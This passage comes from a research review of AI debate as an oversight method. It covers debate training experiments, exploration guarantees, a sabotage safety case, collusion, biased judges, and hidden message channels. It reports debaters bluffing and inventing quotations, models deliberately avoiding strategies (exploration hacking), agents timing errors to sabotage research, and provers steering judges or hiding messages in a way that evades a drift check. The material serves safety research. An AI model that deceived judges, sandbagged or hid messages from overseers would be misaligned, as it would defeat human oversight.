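Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that had the same problem. Its debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B models, and its questions came from MATH, an easier set that the models could already mostly solve. With a weak Llama 3.1 8B judge, solutions became more accurate under debate than under a baseline without a critic, though each was run only once. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the last turn, when the prover could no longer reply.

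Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training compares attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average. As long as the critic's bluster doesn't eliminate this difference, the prover can learn from verdicts that would be useless individually.

The evidence on whether the critic has to learn is mixed. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they conclude that it is essential to train the critic together with the model it criticises. They also cite best-of-N experiments by Gould and colleagues in which criticism improved accuracy but optimising the critic through self-play added little. These experiments used different models and methods, so the results need not conflict, but it is still unclear how much of debate's benefit comes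 from the adversarial training that the theory is about.

### How far these tasks are from recursive debate

| | Reading questions | Both mathematics experiments | Recursive debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the answer | The researchers | The prover | The prover |
| What puts the judge at a disadvantage | It cannot see the passage | It is a weaker model | It cannot check the main claim |
| What the judge decides | Which answer is right | Whether the whole solution is right | Whether one small subclaim is true |
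| Decomposition into subclaims | None | None | In every round |

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. It also read the whole solution, so the debaters never had to direct it to the one step worth checking. Because it ruled on the final answer and not on the reasoning, finding a flawed step did not settle the debate. The answer might still be right, so the judge might have had to solve the problem itself, which recursive debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

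In a variation where the judge was closer to needing help, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge then performed best when the prover could answer the criticism, less well with criticism alone, and worst with neither. When it could reply, the prover became nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge. But the reply did not make the debate honest. The critic mostly bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and the prover responded with capital letters and accusations.

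None of these experiments tested obfuscated arguments. A short mathematics solution has few places to hide an error, and the models that wrote the solutions could probably find most of the errors. The results show that self-play between capable language models can be stable and improve answers, which was in doubt after Guan and Hou's experiment.

### Whether better strategies went untried

Training can also stabilize without reaching equilibrium. A debater may stop improving because no better strategy exists, or because it never tried the better strategy and so was never rewarded for it. Buhl and colleagues use the term "exploration guarantee" for evidence that the models are not missing out on high reward from strategies they haven't explored.

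A model may never try a strategy during training simply by chance. Suppose it would use a certain winning counterargument once in a million attempts, and a training run contains 500,000 attempts. The chance that the counterargument never appears is (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>500,000</sup>, or about 61%. Longer training or more varied sampling solves this problem. Neither helps if the model deliberately avoids the strategy, because the probability of trying it can then be practically zero throughout training.

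Kenton and colleagues' critic is a mild example of a model not fully using an ability it has. Its reward levelled off early, so they trained it separately with known answers against a fixed prover. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic that can recognise an error must still persuade a judge that may be noisy or hard to sway. The flat reward curve alone would not have shown whether the critic was failing to recognise errors or failing to persuade the judge.

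Kenton and colleagues also prompted the prover to give wrong answers, and reinforcement learning overrode the instruction. Accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak. This shows that training can overcome a tendency to avoid the winning strategy if the model still uses that strategy occasionally. If a model reliably avoided it, training would have nothing to reinforce. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild.

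Buhl and colleagues list six possible sources of an exploration guarantee:

- **More training for one side.** This is the test, mentioned earlier, of training the opponent further against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward falls.
- **Best-of-N sampling.** If a trusted model's best attempts earn more than the trained model's, the trained model has missed something.
- **A predictor of exploration.** Another model learns to estimate how much reward further exploration would bring.
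- **Analysis of the weights.** Researchers look for additional training data that would change the reward by an unusual amount, which could indicate a suppressed strategy.
- **Formal explanations of the network.** These would estimate whether training more likely stopped at equilibrium or because of a failure to explore.
- **Deliberately flawed models.** Researchers train models to avoid certain strategies, then test which countermeasures work.

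Developers could run the first two with existing methods. If more training or sampling finds a better strategy, the debaters were not at equilibrium. But finding none doesn't show that they were, because the search may have been too weak, or the opponent in the extra training may have avoided the same replies as before. A trusted model is also likely to be less capable than the trained model, so its best attempts set only a minimum for what the trained model should achieve. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods for looking inside models will be necessary.

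They remain optimistic because the target is well defined. A developer would only have to prove that a model isn't passing up much reward, not that it has no hidden aims. But the guarantee is only as useful as the reward. If a critic had no word limit and explored every strategy, it would become very good at overwhelming the judge, so developers need reliable verdicts before more exploration helps.

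### The safety case built on these guarantees

Buhl and colleagues' safety case shows where this evidence would fit. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, returns something like a research paper, and loses its state when the developers reset the datacentre. A separate copy of the agent answers researchers' questions but cannot run code.

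The claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium depends on three others. First, a pair of debaters with realistic computing power must be able to play the equilibrium, which has to be proved. Second, training must have settled, and diminishing returns would be evidence of that. Third, and hardest to support, it must have settled at the equilibrium of the whole game and not just at a local stopping point. Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main way this third claim could fail, but they call that view "mostly a hunch" and say they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck for ordinary reasons.

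Even at equilibrium, the agent will make some mistakes. The safety case therefore assumes that serious sabotage takes many bad actions and that the agent's error rate is low enough to keep it below that number. Suppose sabotage needs 50 bad actions in one session, and an agent takes 10,000 actions per session with an error rate of 0.1%, so it averages 10 errors per session. If errors are independent, 50 in one session will practically never happen. But the average would also be 10 if the agent made 50 errors in one session out of five and none in the rest, and an agent that chose when to misbehave would concentrate its errors in roughly this way.

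Developers would continue debate training to catch such a pattern early, and would accept the agent's final paper only if it survived several separate debates. These debates would probably all miss an obfuscated argument, as would the 64 separate checks that Shao and colleagues ran on each proof, no matter how well training has converged.

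## Changing what the debaters optimise, including cooperation

In most forms of debate, the prover tries to win and the opponent tries to stop it. Lechner and colleagues question whether debaters should compete while they are still learning what the judge accepts. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can keep giving wrong answers while a cooperating pair quickly learns the right ones, and they suggest exploring training that rewards cooperation. The main difficulty is finding a reward for cooperation that doesn't require knowing the true answers.

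### Learning what an unknown judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues put learning at the centre because they think AI systems will surpass people mainly through what they have learned about the world, and less through raw computation. Their model of debate runs for T rounds, each with four steps:

1. The environment poses a yes-or-no question.
2. The prover answers it.
3. The prover and the opponent take turns arguing for and against that answer.
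4. The judge announces a yes or no, which both debaters see.

The debaters don't know which rule the judge uses to reach verdicts, but they have a list of possible rules that includes the real one. Under each rule, every question has one true answer, the one the prover can defend whatever the opponent says. A wrong answer can win only if the opponent misses a reply that would have defeated it.

The model measures success by the number of mistakes (rounds in which the prover's answer is wrong), even though the debaters are never told the true answers. In the earlier work on no-regret play, by contrast, the payoffs were fixed and an oracle could search them.

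### Why regret limits mistakes

A debater's loss is the number of rounds it loses. Since one side loses each round, the two losses add up to T.

The opponent cannot avoid losing a round in which the prover gives the true answer and defends it so well that no reply could win. Such rounds are called irrefutable, and U is the number of them. The opponent's regret is its loss minus U. The prover could have won every round if it had known the judge's rule, so its regret equals its loss.

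The prover is right in every irrefutable round, so all its mistakes fall in the other T − U rounds. Therefore

mistakes ≤ T − U = prover's loss + opponent's loss − U = prover's regret + opponent's regret.

Suppose 70 of 100 rounds are irrefutable and the prover loses 10. The opponent loses the other 90, so its regret is 20, and the prover has made at most 30 mistakes. The prover won 90% of the rounds, but up to 20 of those wins could have been for wrong answers that the opponent failed to refute.

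Minimising worst-case loss gives no such protection. The worst case for an opponent is a prover that always gives the true answer with an irrefutable argument. Every opponent loses all T rounds against that prover, so every strategy has the same worst-case loss, whether it agrees with everything or refutes every error.

### An opponent that always agrees

A small example shows how much damage the agreeable opponent can do. The question is the same in every round, and its true answer, b, is 0 or 1. The prover gives an answer and one of two arguments, only one of which is sound. The opponent replies with 0 or 1. The table gives the judge's verdict.

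| Prover's argument | Opponent replies 0 | Opponent replies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | b | b |
| Unsound | 0 | 1 |

With the sound argument, the verdict is always the true answer. With the unsound one, the judge simply follows the opponent.

The prover can choose from four combinations of answer and argument. Its best strategy is to pick one at random, keep it while it wins, and replace it with an untried one when it loses. On average, it loses at most (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 debates, one for each losing combination it tries.

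Suppose the opponent always repeats the prover's answer. A quarter of the time, the prover starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. It then wins all T rounds and never changes its answer, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. The prover can also start with the wrong answer and the sound argument, lose once, and then switch to the unsound argument for the same wrong answer. This raises its chance of getting stuck to one in three.

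If the opponent always contradicts the prover, only the right answer with the sound argument survives. This opponent has no regret because it wins every round it could have won. The averages over 1,000 rounds are as follows.

| Opponent | Debates the prover loses | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0.25 | About 333 |
| Always disagrees | 1.5 | 1 |

Lechner and colleagues prove bounds of at least T/4 mistakes for debaters that minimise worst-case loss and at most 1.5 for those that minimise worst-case regret. The prover loses fewer debates in the run where it is wrong a third of the time, so choosing its opponent by the prover's reward alone would lead to the wrong choice.

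This result applies less to ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise worst-case loss. A trained opponent is rewarded for how it does against the prover it meets, and whenever that prover uses the unsound argument, disagreeing gets more reward than agreeing. Kenton and colleagues trained on differences in reward between versions of the same turn. In an irrefutable round, all the opponent's replies get the same reward, so the unavoidable loss has no effect on training. Their method therefore already behaves more like regret minimisation than the strategy that fails in the theorem.

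Developers also can't easily use regret as a reward. To know whether a round was irrefutable, they would need to know how the judge would have responded to every possible reply. Regret is more useful for interpreting the prover's win rate, which, as in prover-estimator debate, means little if the opponent is weak.

### When opposed debaters fail to learn

Lechner and colleagues then argue that even regret minimisers can do much worse than cooperating debaters. Their example has one special question and infinitely many numbered questions. The judge's verdict on the special question always reveals its true answer, whatever the debaters say. The debaters know that the answer to every numbered question is no. But each numbered question has its own sound argument, which the prover has to guess from two options. An unsound argument for the right answer loses if the opponent disputes it.

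Cooperating debaters answer no to all the numbered questions. They guess the answer to the special question the first time and copy the verdict from then on, so they make at most one mistake.

For an opposed prover, the worst case is a series of new numbered questions. The prover answers each one correctly but guesses the wrong argument half the time, so its expected regret over T rounds is T/2. No strategy can do better on that series. A prover that minimises worst-case regret can therefore play badly elsewhere, as long as its expected losses never exceed half its debates. For example, it can ignore the verdicts and answer the special question by tossing a coin every time. If every round uses the special question, this prover is wrong in half the rounds on average.

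The proof doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that learning in such cases is "impossible" for adversarial debaters. A prover that remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst-case regret of T/2, so it counts as equally optimal, yet it makes at most one mistake against the same opponent. Opposed debaters can therefore learn in this example, although minimising worst-case regret doesn't require them to. The problem resembles the one with worst-case loss, because once one situation is hopeless, the standard doesn't depend on how the debaters play in all the others.

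### The debate learning dimension

Lechner and colleagues determine exactly how many mistakes are unavoidable for cooperating debaters, using a game between the debaters and the environment. In each round, the environment poses a question, the debaters choose an answer and a complete debate, and the environment chooses the verdict. The verdicts so far must always fit at least one rule on the list. Of the rules that fit every verdict, the environment finally picks the one that makes the largest number of the debaters' answers wrong.

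The debate learning dimension is the largest number of mistakes that the environment can force in this contest. If the dimension is finite, it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomising. If it is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit. Unlike learners in ordinary online learning, the debaters never find out whether a guess was right, so they must keep a separate count of their possible mistakes under every rule that still fits.

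One of the paper's constructions works like a search for a software bug. Suppose a function either works or has a bug that only one of 40 test inputs reveals. In each round, each debater names an input, and the judge says "bug" if either input reveals one. Cooperating debaters try two new inputs per round and alternate between answering "bug" and "no bug". After 20 rounds, they know whether the function has a bug and have made at most 10 mistakes. No fixed strategy can guarantee fewer, so the dimension is 10.

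This example suggests a more realistic drawback of opposition, although Lechner and colleagues don't compare opposed debaters on it. A debater rewarded for the verdict "no bug" has an incentive to repeat an input already shown to be harmless. Only the other debater is then searching, so the search can take about 40 rounds, and a prover that alternates its answers can make about 20 mistakes. Cooperating debaters learn faster because they choose arguments for the information they provide. But the advantage is only a factor of two, and a rule against repeating inputs would give opposed debaters the same advantage without changing their rewards.

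It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The optimal cooperative algorithm considers every possible rule and every way the debate might continue, which is infeasible for anything as complicated as human judgement. The debaters also need the list of rules in advance. Lechner and colleagues designed their examples to make the proofs work, with only a few arguments to choose from, and they report no training experiments. The bounds require a judge that never errs, and the same paper finds that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes.

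### What could reward cooperation

The cooperative result assumes that both debaters choose whatever minimises the prover's mistakes. This is part of the theorem's definition of a cooperative learner, but in an AI system, oversight was supposed to produce the wish to give correct answers. Developers could reward both debaters for avoiding mistakes only if they could count the mistakes, so the circularity objection to labels applies here too.

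The simplest substitute is to reward both debaters whenever the judge accepts the prover's answer. In the four-combination example, this reward favours the opponent that always agrees. With that opponent, the prover loses only a quarter of a debate on average over the whole run, and both debaters receive nearly the maximum reward even though a third of the answers are wrong. The opponent that always disagrees is the one that teaches the prover the truth, but it would lower their shared reward.

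Rewarding agreement between the debaters has a similar problem. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested debates about whether a language model's response contained an error. Debaters told to reach consensus often repeated each other's arguments, and a stronger model could give up a correct view to agree with a weaker one. Debaters assigned opposing positions invented evidence and made overconfident claims. The best results came from telling the debaters to supply missing evidence and acknowledge each other's correct points.

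This shows that the instructions matter, but it doesn't provide a training reward. In the theory behind the collaborative version, each debater's reward is the mutual information between its message and the true answer, which measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about that answer. A developer who doesn't have the true answers can't calculate this reward. The theoretical comparison also favours collaboration, because it evaluates competitive debate at its worst equilibrium for the judge and collaborative debate at its best. The paper acknowledges that the competitive game may have informative equilibria as well as the one in which messages carry no information.

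*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses instructions to make the debaters cooperate. Two models start with different answers, look for the point their disagreement depends on, and may adopt each other's view. On three sets of expert-level questions, a weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with a debate in which neither model could change its answer.

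A simplified version of their analysis shows where the gain comes from. Suppose one of the two initial answers is right, and the judge accepts any answer on which the models agree but can only toss a coin when they disagree. Let R be the probability that both end up right and W the probability that both end up wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

R + ½(1 − R − W) = ½ + ½(R − W).

If both models end up right 60% of the time and both end up wrong 20% of the time, the judge is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the debate always ends in disagreement. The judge contributes nothing to this improvement, which comes entirely from the models agreeing on the right answer more often than on a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for both methods. Their experiment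 therefore supports cooperation between models that already try to be truthful, but doesn't show how to train such models.

Peer prediction comes closer to a usable reward. It scores a model's answer by how well it helps to predict what other models say, so it doesn't need true labels. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses these scores to rank a model's responses and trains on the rankings. The paper states a theorem that honest, informative answers are in each model's interest if all participants share the same prior beliefs, an assumption it calls unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. Even when the assumption holds, the method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, which helps little if all the models share a mistaken belief.

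A cooperative goal can also be hard to learn even when true answers are available. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for convincing the judge of the truth, which is close to a cooperative opponent's goal, and the critic improved only slowly. They found that getting the judge to adopt the correct solution after a flawed derivation seemed considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. A correct reward may therefore not be enough to produce a helpful opponent.

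### Paying debaters to concede

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed a different alternative to winner-takes-all debate, in which a debater can gain by conceding. Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has a defeater, an explanation that shows a person what is wrong with it. The judge scores each statement when it is made, assuming for the moment that nothing will refute it. A debater earns 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing, while the debater whose argument is refuted loses 2 points.

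In the essay's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 note. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. Each system has refuted the other once, so each finishes with −1.

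To discourage a losing debater from lying, the penalty for a refuted lie has to exceed the gain from telling it. Suppose a lie gains 1 and the opponent refutes it with probability q. With a penalty of 1, the lie earns 1 − q on average, which is never worse than the 0 for conceding. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2q, which is negative once q exceeds one half. For example, if the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn and the opponent refutes every lie it has time to answer, then q is 0.9, and a lie earns 0.1 under the smaller penalty and −0.8 under the larger one.

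But the same penalty can discourage an honest critic from objecting. Suppose the first debater lies, and an honest refutation has a 60% chance of meeting a false but convincing reply. The critic would earn 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 on average by objecting and 0 by conceding, so it concedes and the lie goes unchallenged. Rohin Shah raised this objection in the comments and considered the result worse than under zero-sum scoring, where a debater has no reason to concede so early. Demski agreed that it was "really bad".

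Shah also argued more generally that if every argument, honest or dishonest, has a convincing reply, no way of scoring the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes the two kinds of argument. But if some honest arguments have no convincing reply, honesty can already win under zero-sum scoring. Demski later added a note to the essay conceding that it gave little reason to prefer the non-zero-sum version.

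The remaining argument was about training. Even if convincing lies always exist, they might be harder to find than honest refutations. Two debaters that were already honest might then stay honest, because lying well takes skills that a small training update wouldn't provide. Demski thought it would be hard to gain confidence in the assumptions behind this argument.

The proposal has two other possible advantages for training. First, each statement's score depends only on the judge's reaction and the next reply, so a debater learns which statement lost it points. Second, both debaters are supposed to be honest, so a developer with a reliable lie detector could penalise either of them for lying. This wouldn't work in a debate with assigned opposing answers, because one side has to defend a false answer. The proposal has less of an advantage over protocols such as prover-estimator debate, where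 the opponent can do its job honestly. However, honest debaters concede as soon as they can, so they get little practice at answering dishonest objections.

### The risk of collusion

A commenter on Demski's essay raised the usual objection to any non-zero-sum debate, that it may reward the debaters for colluding. The essay quotes an example from Vojtech Kovarik in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should still speak if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to stay silent if confusion makes both debaters lose.

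Demski replied that the worry about collusion treats the training process too much like a person. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. If training rewards each player only for its immediate payoff, both learn to defect. Debaters trained on the score for each statement might likewise keep attacking each other even when silence would benefit them both. Demski acknowledged that this argument could fail if a model developed longer-term goals of its own.

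That reply doesn't help when the debaters share a reward at the end of the debate, because each then gains immediately from whatever helps the pair. If one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a single update could also teach both sides to mislead the judge in the same way.

Shared rewards would also undermine the existing soundness guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, soundness depends on the estimator playing close to its best reply, and an estimator rewarded for the prover's success has no incentive to learn that reply. The calculated opponent in the sensitivity-based protocol avoids this problem because it has no reward, so a developer could keep it as a check on a prover that trains with a cooperative partner.

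## What every remedy assumes about the judge and the debaters

The four kinds of remedy change how the debaters argue or learn, but the rewards still depend on the judge's verdicts. All four assume that the judge is right about small claims, that the opponent knows roughly what the prover knows, and that a debate succeeds if the verdict is correct.

### A few wrong verdicts, many mistakes

Lechner and colleagues also find that when up to k verdicts are wrong, their learning debaters may make on the order of k·d mistakes. Here d is the debate learning dimension, the number of mistakes that are unavoidable even with a perfect judge.

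The earlier search for a software bug, with 40 test inputs and d = 10, illustrates how their abstract proof works. Suppose the judge wrongly says "no bug" the first k times that the debaters try the revealing input. The debaters then have to try each input k + 1 times, instead of once, to rule it out, and until they finish they can only guess whether the bug exists. With k = 100, the proof shows that any pair of debaters makes almost 1,000 mistakes on average in the first 4,000 rounds, so about a quarter of their answers are wrong even though at most 2.5% of the judge's verdicts are.

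In ordinary online learning, a learner normally sees the correct answer after each guess. If k of the answers it sees are wrong, the learner makes at most k + O(√(kL) + L) mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of d. With L = 10 and k = 100, that is about 142 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. Debaters do worse because they see only a verdict on the arguments they chose, and a wrong verdict can hide the one informative argument.

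Cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd. They run 4k copies of the best learning strategy for a perfect judge. In each round the copies vote on the answer, and one randomly chosen copy picks the arguments and is the only one to receive the verdict. At most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict. When the vote goes wrong, at least 2k copies were wrong, and at least k of those have received only correct verdicts. The randomly chosen copy has at least a one-in-four chance of being one of these, and if it is, it uses up one of the d mistakes it can make. The 4k copies can make at most 4kd such mistakes in total, so the vote goes wrong at most 16kd times on average.

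The lower bound comes from a specially built case in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. A judge that erred at random in 2.5% of rounds would practically never miss the same bug 100 times in a row. In the mathematics experiments discussed by Kenton and colleagues, provers improved even under judges that were often wrong. Random errors can still prevent learning if they are common enough. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, three of every four combinations of arguments produce the right verdict, and debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, regardless of the arguments, right and wrong verdicts become equally common, so the debaters learn nothing and are wrong half the time.

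### Subclaims written for a biased judge

Asking for several verdicts does not remove a bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. In debate, the prover also writes the claims the judge sees.

Suppose the judge accepts any claim that sounds positive and rejects any that sounds negative. In a prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4, the estimator has reached the last decomposition and given a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a steel beam is sound. The prover says "too low" and offers a positive-sounding paraphrase of the claim as its only subclaim. If the estimator gives the paraphrase 0.5 as well, the judge accepts it and the prover earns 0.5. If the estimator predicts the verdict and gives 1, it contradicts its earlier estimate and loses 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. An earlier estimate of 1 would not have helped, because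 the prover could have said "too high" and chosen a negative-sounding paraphrase. The prover therefore earns at least 0.125, which is 32 times the honest payoff of 1/256, whether or not the beam is sound.

The sensitivity-based protocol has the same weakness. It finds false subclaims by picking at random, but a prover loses only if the judge recognises them as false.

A prover can exploit a judge's bias without being told about it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Verdicts from judges with a shared bias are correlated, and the post on the paper warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

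### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving notes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that the debate safety case treats systematic human error as a weak point. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that no one knows which. The opponent chooses a classifier that may pick out at most that fraction of questions. The opponent may then rewrite the judge's answer whenever the debate asks one of them.

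An opponent that knows which questions the judge gets wrong can correct those answers, so a prover cannot win by relying on the judge's errors. A dishonest opponent can instead make the same share of correct answers wrong, so an honest prover needs an argument that holds up despite those errors. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that withstands errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

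It is hard to decide which questions ε should be a fraction of. One option is the questions people normally face, but trained debaters may ask very unusual questions, all of which could fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. Another is the questions that arise in debates. Developers can observe those directly but have less reason to think the judge is usually right about them.

A commenter sees a related problem for narrow topics. If the debate is about whether one computer program ever halts, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so the opponent could rewrite every useful answer. The same commenter asks how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. One reply is that teams of experts with more time could check a sample. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, but this bases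 ε on whether the system still makes progress rather than on what is safe.

Irving suggests using a frozen copy of the opponent as the classifier. The developer resets the copy after every question to keep its answers consistent, and samples questions to check that it doesn't pick out too many of them. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began. In the post, Irving proposes the rule without testing it and is unsure how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

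### An opponent that knows what the prover knows

In prover-estimator debate, a more capable prover can always ask harder questions, so no fixed estimator size would be enough. The soundness proof therefore measures the estimator's size relative to the prover's. It shows only that an estimator with the same abilities as the prover, and enough extra computation to use them many times, can avoid being exploited. This suits a training run in which both debaters are copies of one model and the estimator can read everything the prover has read.

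The promise fails if the prover has private information. Suppose the prover made x by multiplying two primes that it kept secret, and then claims that x is prime. It knows which of the ten intervals contains a factor, but the estimator doesn't, and gives each interval a probability of 0.9 of containing none. The prover picks the interval with the factor, says "too high", and earns 0.9 when the judge checks it. The prover gets this reward even though the verdict shows that its original answer was false. A prover that is much stronger than its opponent, or trained on different data, might have such an advantage on many questions.

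Yet two debaters with identical knowledge may have little to add to each other. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, compares debate with RLAIF, which trains a single model without an opponent. Young represents each model's knowledge as a subspace, meaning all the combinations of certain directions in a space of possible outputs. A single direction w, of length 1, represents what the judge values. A model's best score is the length of w's projection onto its subspace, and Young assumes that a debate can use both subspaces together. If the better model scores K alone, and the other model's subspace adds a further part of w with length η, then by Pythagoras debate gains

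√(K² + η²) − K.

With K = 0.6, the gain is 0.008 when η is 0.1, 0.032 when η is 0.2 and 0.4 when η is 0.8. Debate therefore gains very little from small differences in useful knowledge but can gain much more from large ones. When the models know the same things, η is 0 and debate gains nothing. Irving and colleagues pointed out that using the same weights for both debaters makes them evenly matched, but in Young's model it also removes the benefit of having two debaters.

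The two lines of theory conflict on how much the opponent should know. An opponent that knows everything the prover knows, and more, is ideal for soundness. But Young's formula again gives a gain of zero, because the developer could have asked the opponent alone.

In Young's model, however, the judge scores every output perfectly, so the model leaves out the main reason for having an opponent, which is to correct the judge. Young's result is therefore better evidence about pooling knowledge than about catching lies. Kenton and colleagues used the same AI model in both roles, and criticism still made the prover more accurate and kept it from exploiting a weak judge.

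The formula also implies less about nearly identical models than Young suggests. Two lines that cross at an angle of one degree span the same plane as two at right angles, so a tiny difference between the models can produce a large η. Further assumptions are needed to show that the gain shrinks smoothly as the models become more alike, for example that w lies equally close to both.

Even when the debaters have different knowledge, competition can stop them from combining it. Suppose one model knows the medicine and the other knows the statistics. An answer that uses both is worth 10 to each of them, two guarded answers are worth 6, and one open answer with one guarded answer is worth 2. Each model also gets a bonus for arguing only for its own position. Once the bonus exceeds 10 − 6 = 4, the model that speaks first does better by holding back, and the other then holds back too. Young assumes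 this bonus, so the calculation doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a trained system.

### Winning honestly while steering the judge

A prover with the right answer often has several true arguments for it, and the verdict is the same whichever it uses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a prover could do with this freedom. In the paper's example, a prover in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe also aims to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It therefore chooses evidence that points to maintenance when proving that the bridge is unsafe.

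One version of doubly-efficient debate allows for varying human verdicts. At each step, the prover reports the probability of a yes, and a random draw with that probability settles the step. An honest prover can only estimate these probabilities from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. A prover can therefore hide a yes-or-no message by adding a small amount Δ to every report for yes and subtracting Δ for no. Someone who sees enough of the draws can work out the message.

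The trade-off is proved as a theorem, not measured on trained models. If errors of at most e at every step of a computation change the probability of its final answer by at most e, then any Δ below 1/2,400 leaves the prover's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's own chance of saying yes. Over T steps, the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge has received a fixed share of the message. With Δ near 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so this channel is slow. (The paper's discussion gives the growth as ΔT, which would reach 1 after 2,400 steps, but the theorem has Δ²T.) Choosing which evidence to present about the bridge could convey the same message in a sentence, though the theorem doesn't cover that.

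Holland and colleagues' countermeasure lets the opponent challenge the total drift over a window of recent steps, where a consistent bias adds up but honest sampling errors mostly cancel. When a correct answer is at stake, an unbiased prover still wins at least 60% of the time, and a prover whose bias is large enough for the window wins at most 1 time in 150. In the example above, a window of 256 steps would catch a bias of 1/2,400. But with the constants used in the proof, settling one challenge takes about 11 billion samples, and for steps that depend on human judgement, each sample is a human answer.

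A prover could also avoid the check by adding Δ at odd steps and subtracting it at even steps to send a yes, and doing the reverse to send a no. The drift over any even-length window would be close to zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the message. Holland and colleagues claim only that their check limits the strategy they study, not that it keeps the record free of hidden information.

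### Making the free choices random

In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Pfau and Irving worry about what this freedom allows across many tasks. If researchers regularly ask an AI system which experiments to run, each piece of advice could be sound while the advice as a whole steers them away from a problem they have overlooked. A system that writes correct code could also choose designs that make a later attack easier.

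One response is to reward the system for varying its outputs, so that its choices among good solutions are close to random. But a model can earn that reward by varying the names of variables in its code while making every important choice the same way. Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. The opponent secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil".
2. The prover produces an output for the task.
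3. If the classifier does not label the output evil, the prover wins.
4. If it does, the opponent wins only if it can produce a similar output that scores about as well and is not labelled evil.

Suppose a task has four equally good solutions. If the prover always gives the same one, the opponent can learn to label it evil and win every time. If the prover instead picks one of the four at random, with equal probability, it loses only a quarter of the time, whichever one the opponent labels. The prover does this at equilibrium, so its choices can't serve a hidden aim.

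An even spread is safe only if enough of the solutions are good. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score. For example, a small repair might remove a security flaw from working code. Under this assumption, the prover gives a good output at least half the time, a weak guarantee that they present as a starting point. They also assume unlimited computing power in their equilibrium argument, but hope that limiting the opponent to classifiers described by short prompts would make the game easier to learn.

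In the comments, a critic objects that the game could make a good system worse. An opponent that can label bad outputs evil can presumably label good ones evil too, which would force a prover that would always have behaved well to behave badly some of the time. The reply is that most short prompts describe harmless features, such as which paper a suggestion draws on, and that a prover with a hidden aim would find it hard to pursue it across many tasks. According to the reply, though, making bad outputs rare would require much stronger assumptions, which probably don't hold for backdoors in code.

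The critic would rather penalise the system for departing from what a careful human would have written next. This directly discourages strange outputs, but it needs new human examples and could limit the system to human ability. One proposed test of the game is to train a model on code with security flaws and then on the game. If its rate of flawed code soon returned to normal, that would be good evidence for the method.

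### How the four remedies bear on these assumptions

In the table, "proved" marks a judgement that follows from a theorem. The others are inferences from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Wrong or biased verdicts | Unequal knowledge | Choice among true arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
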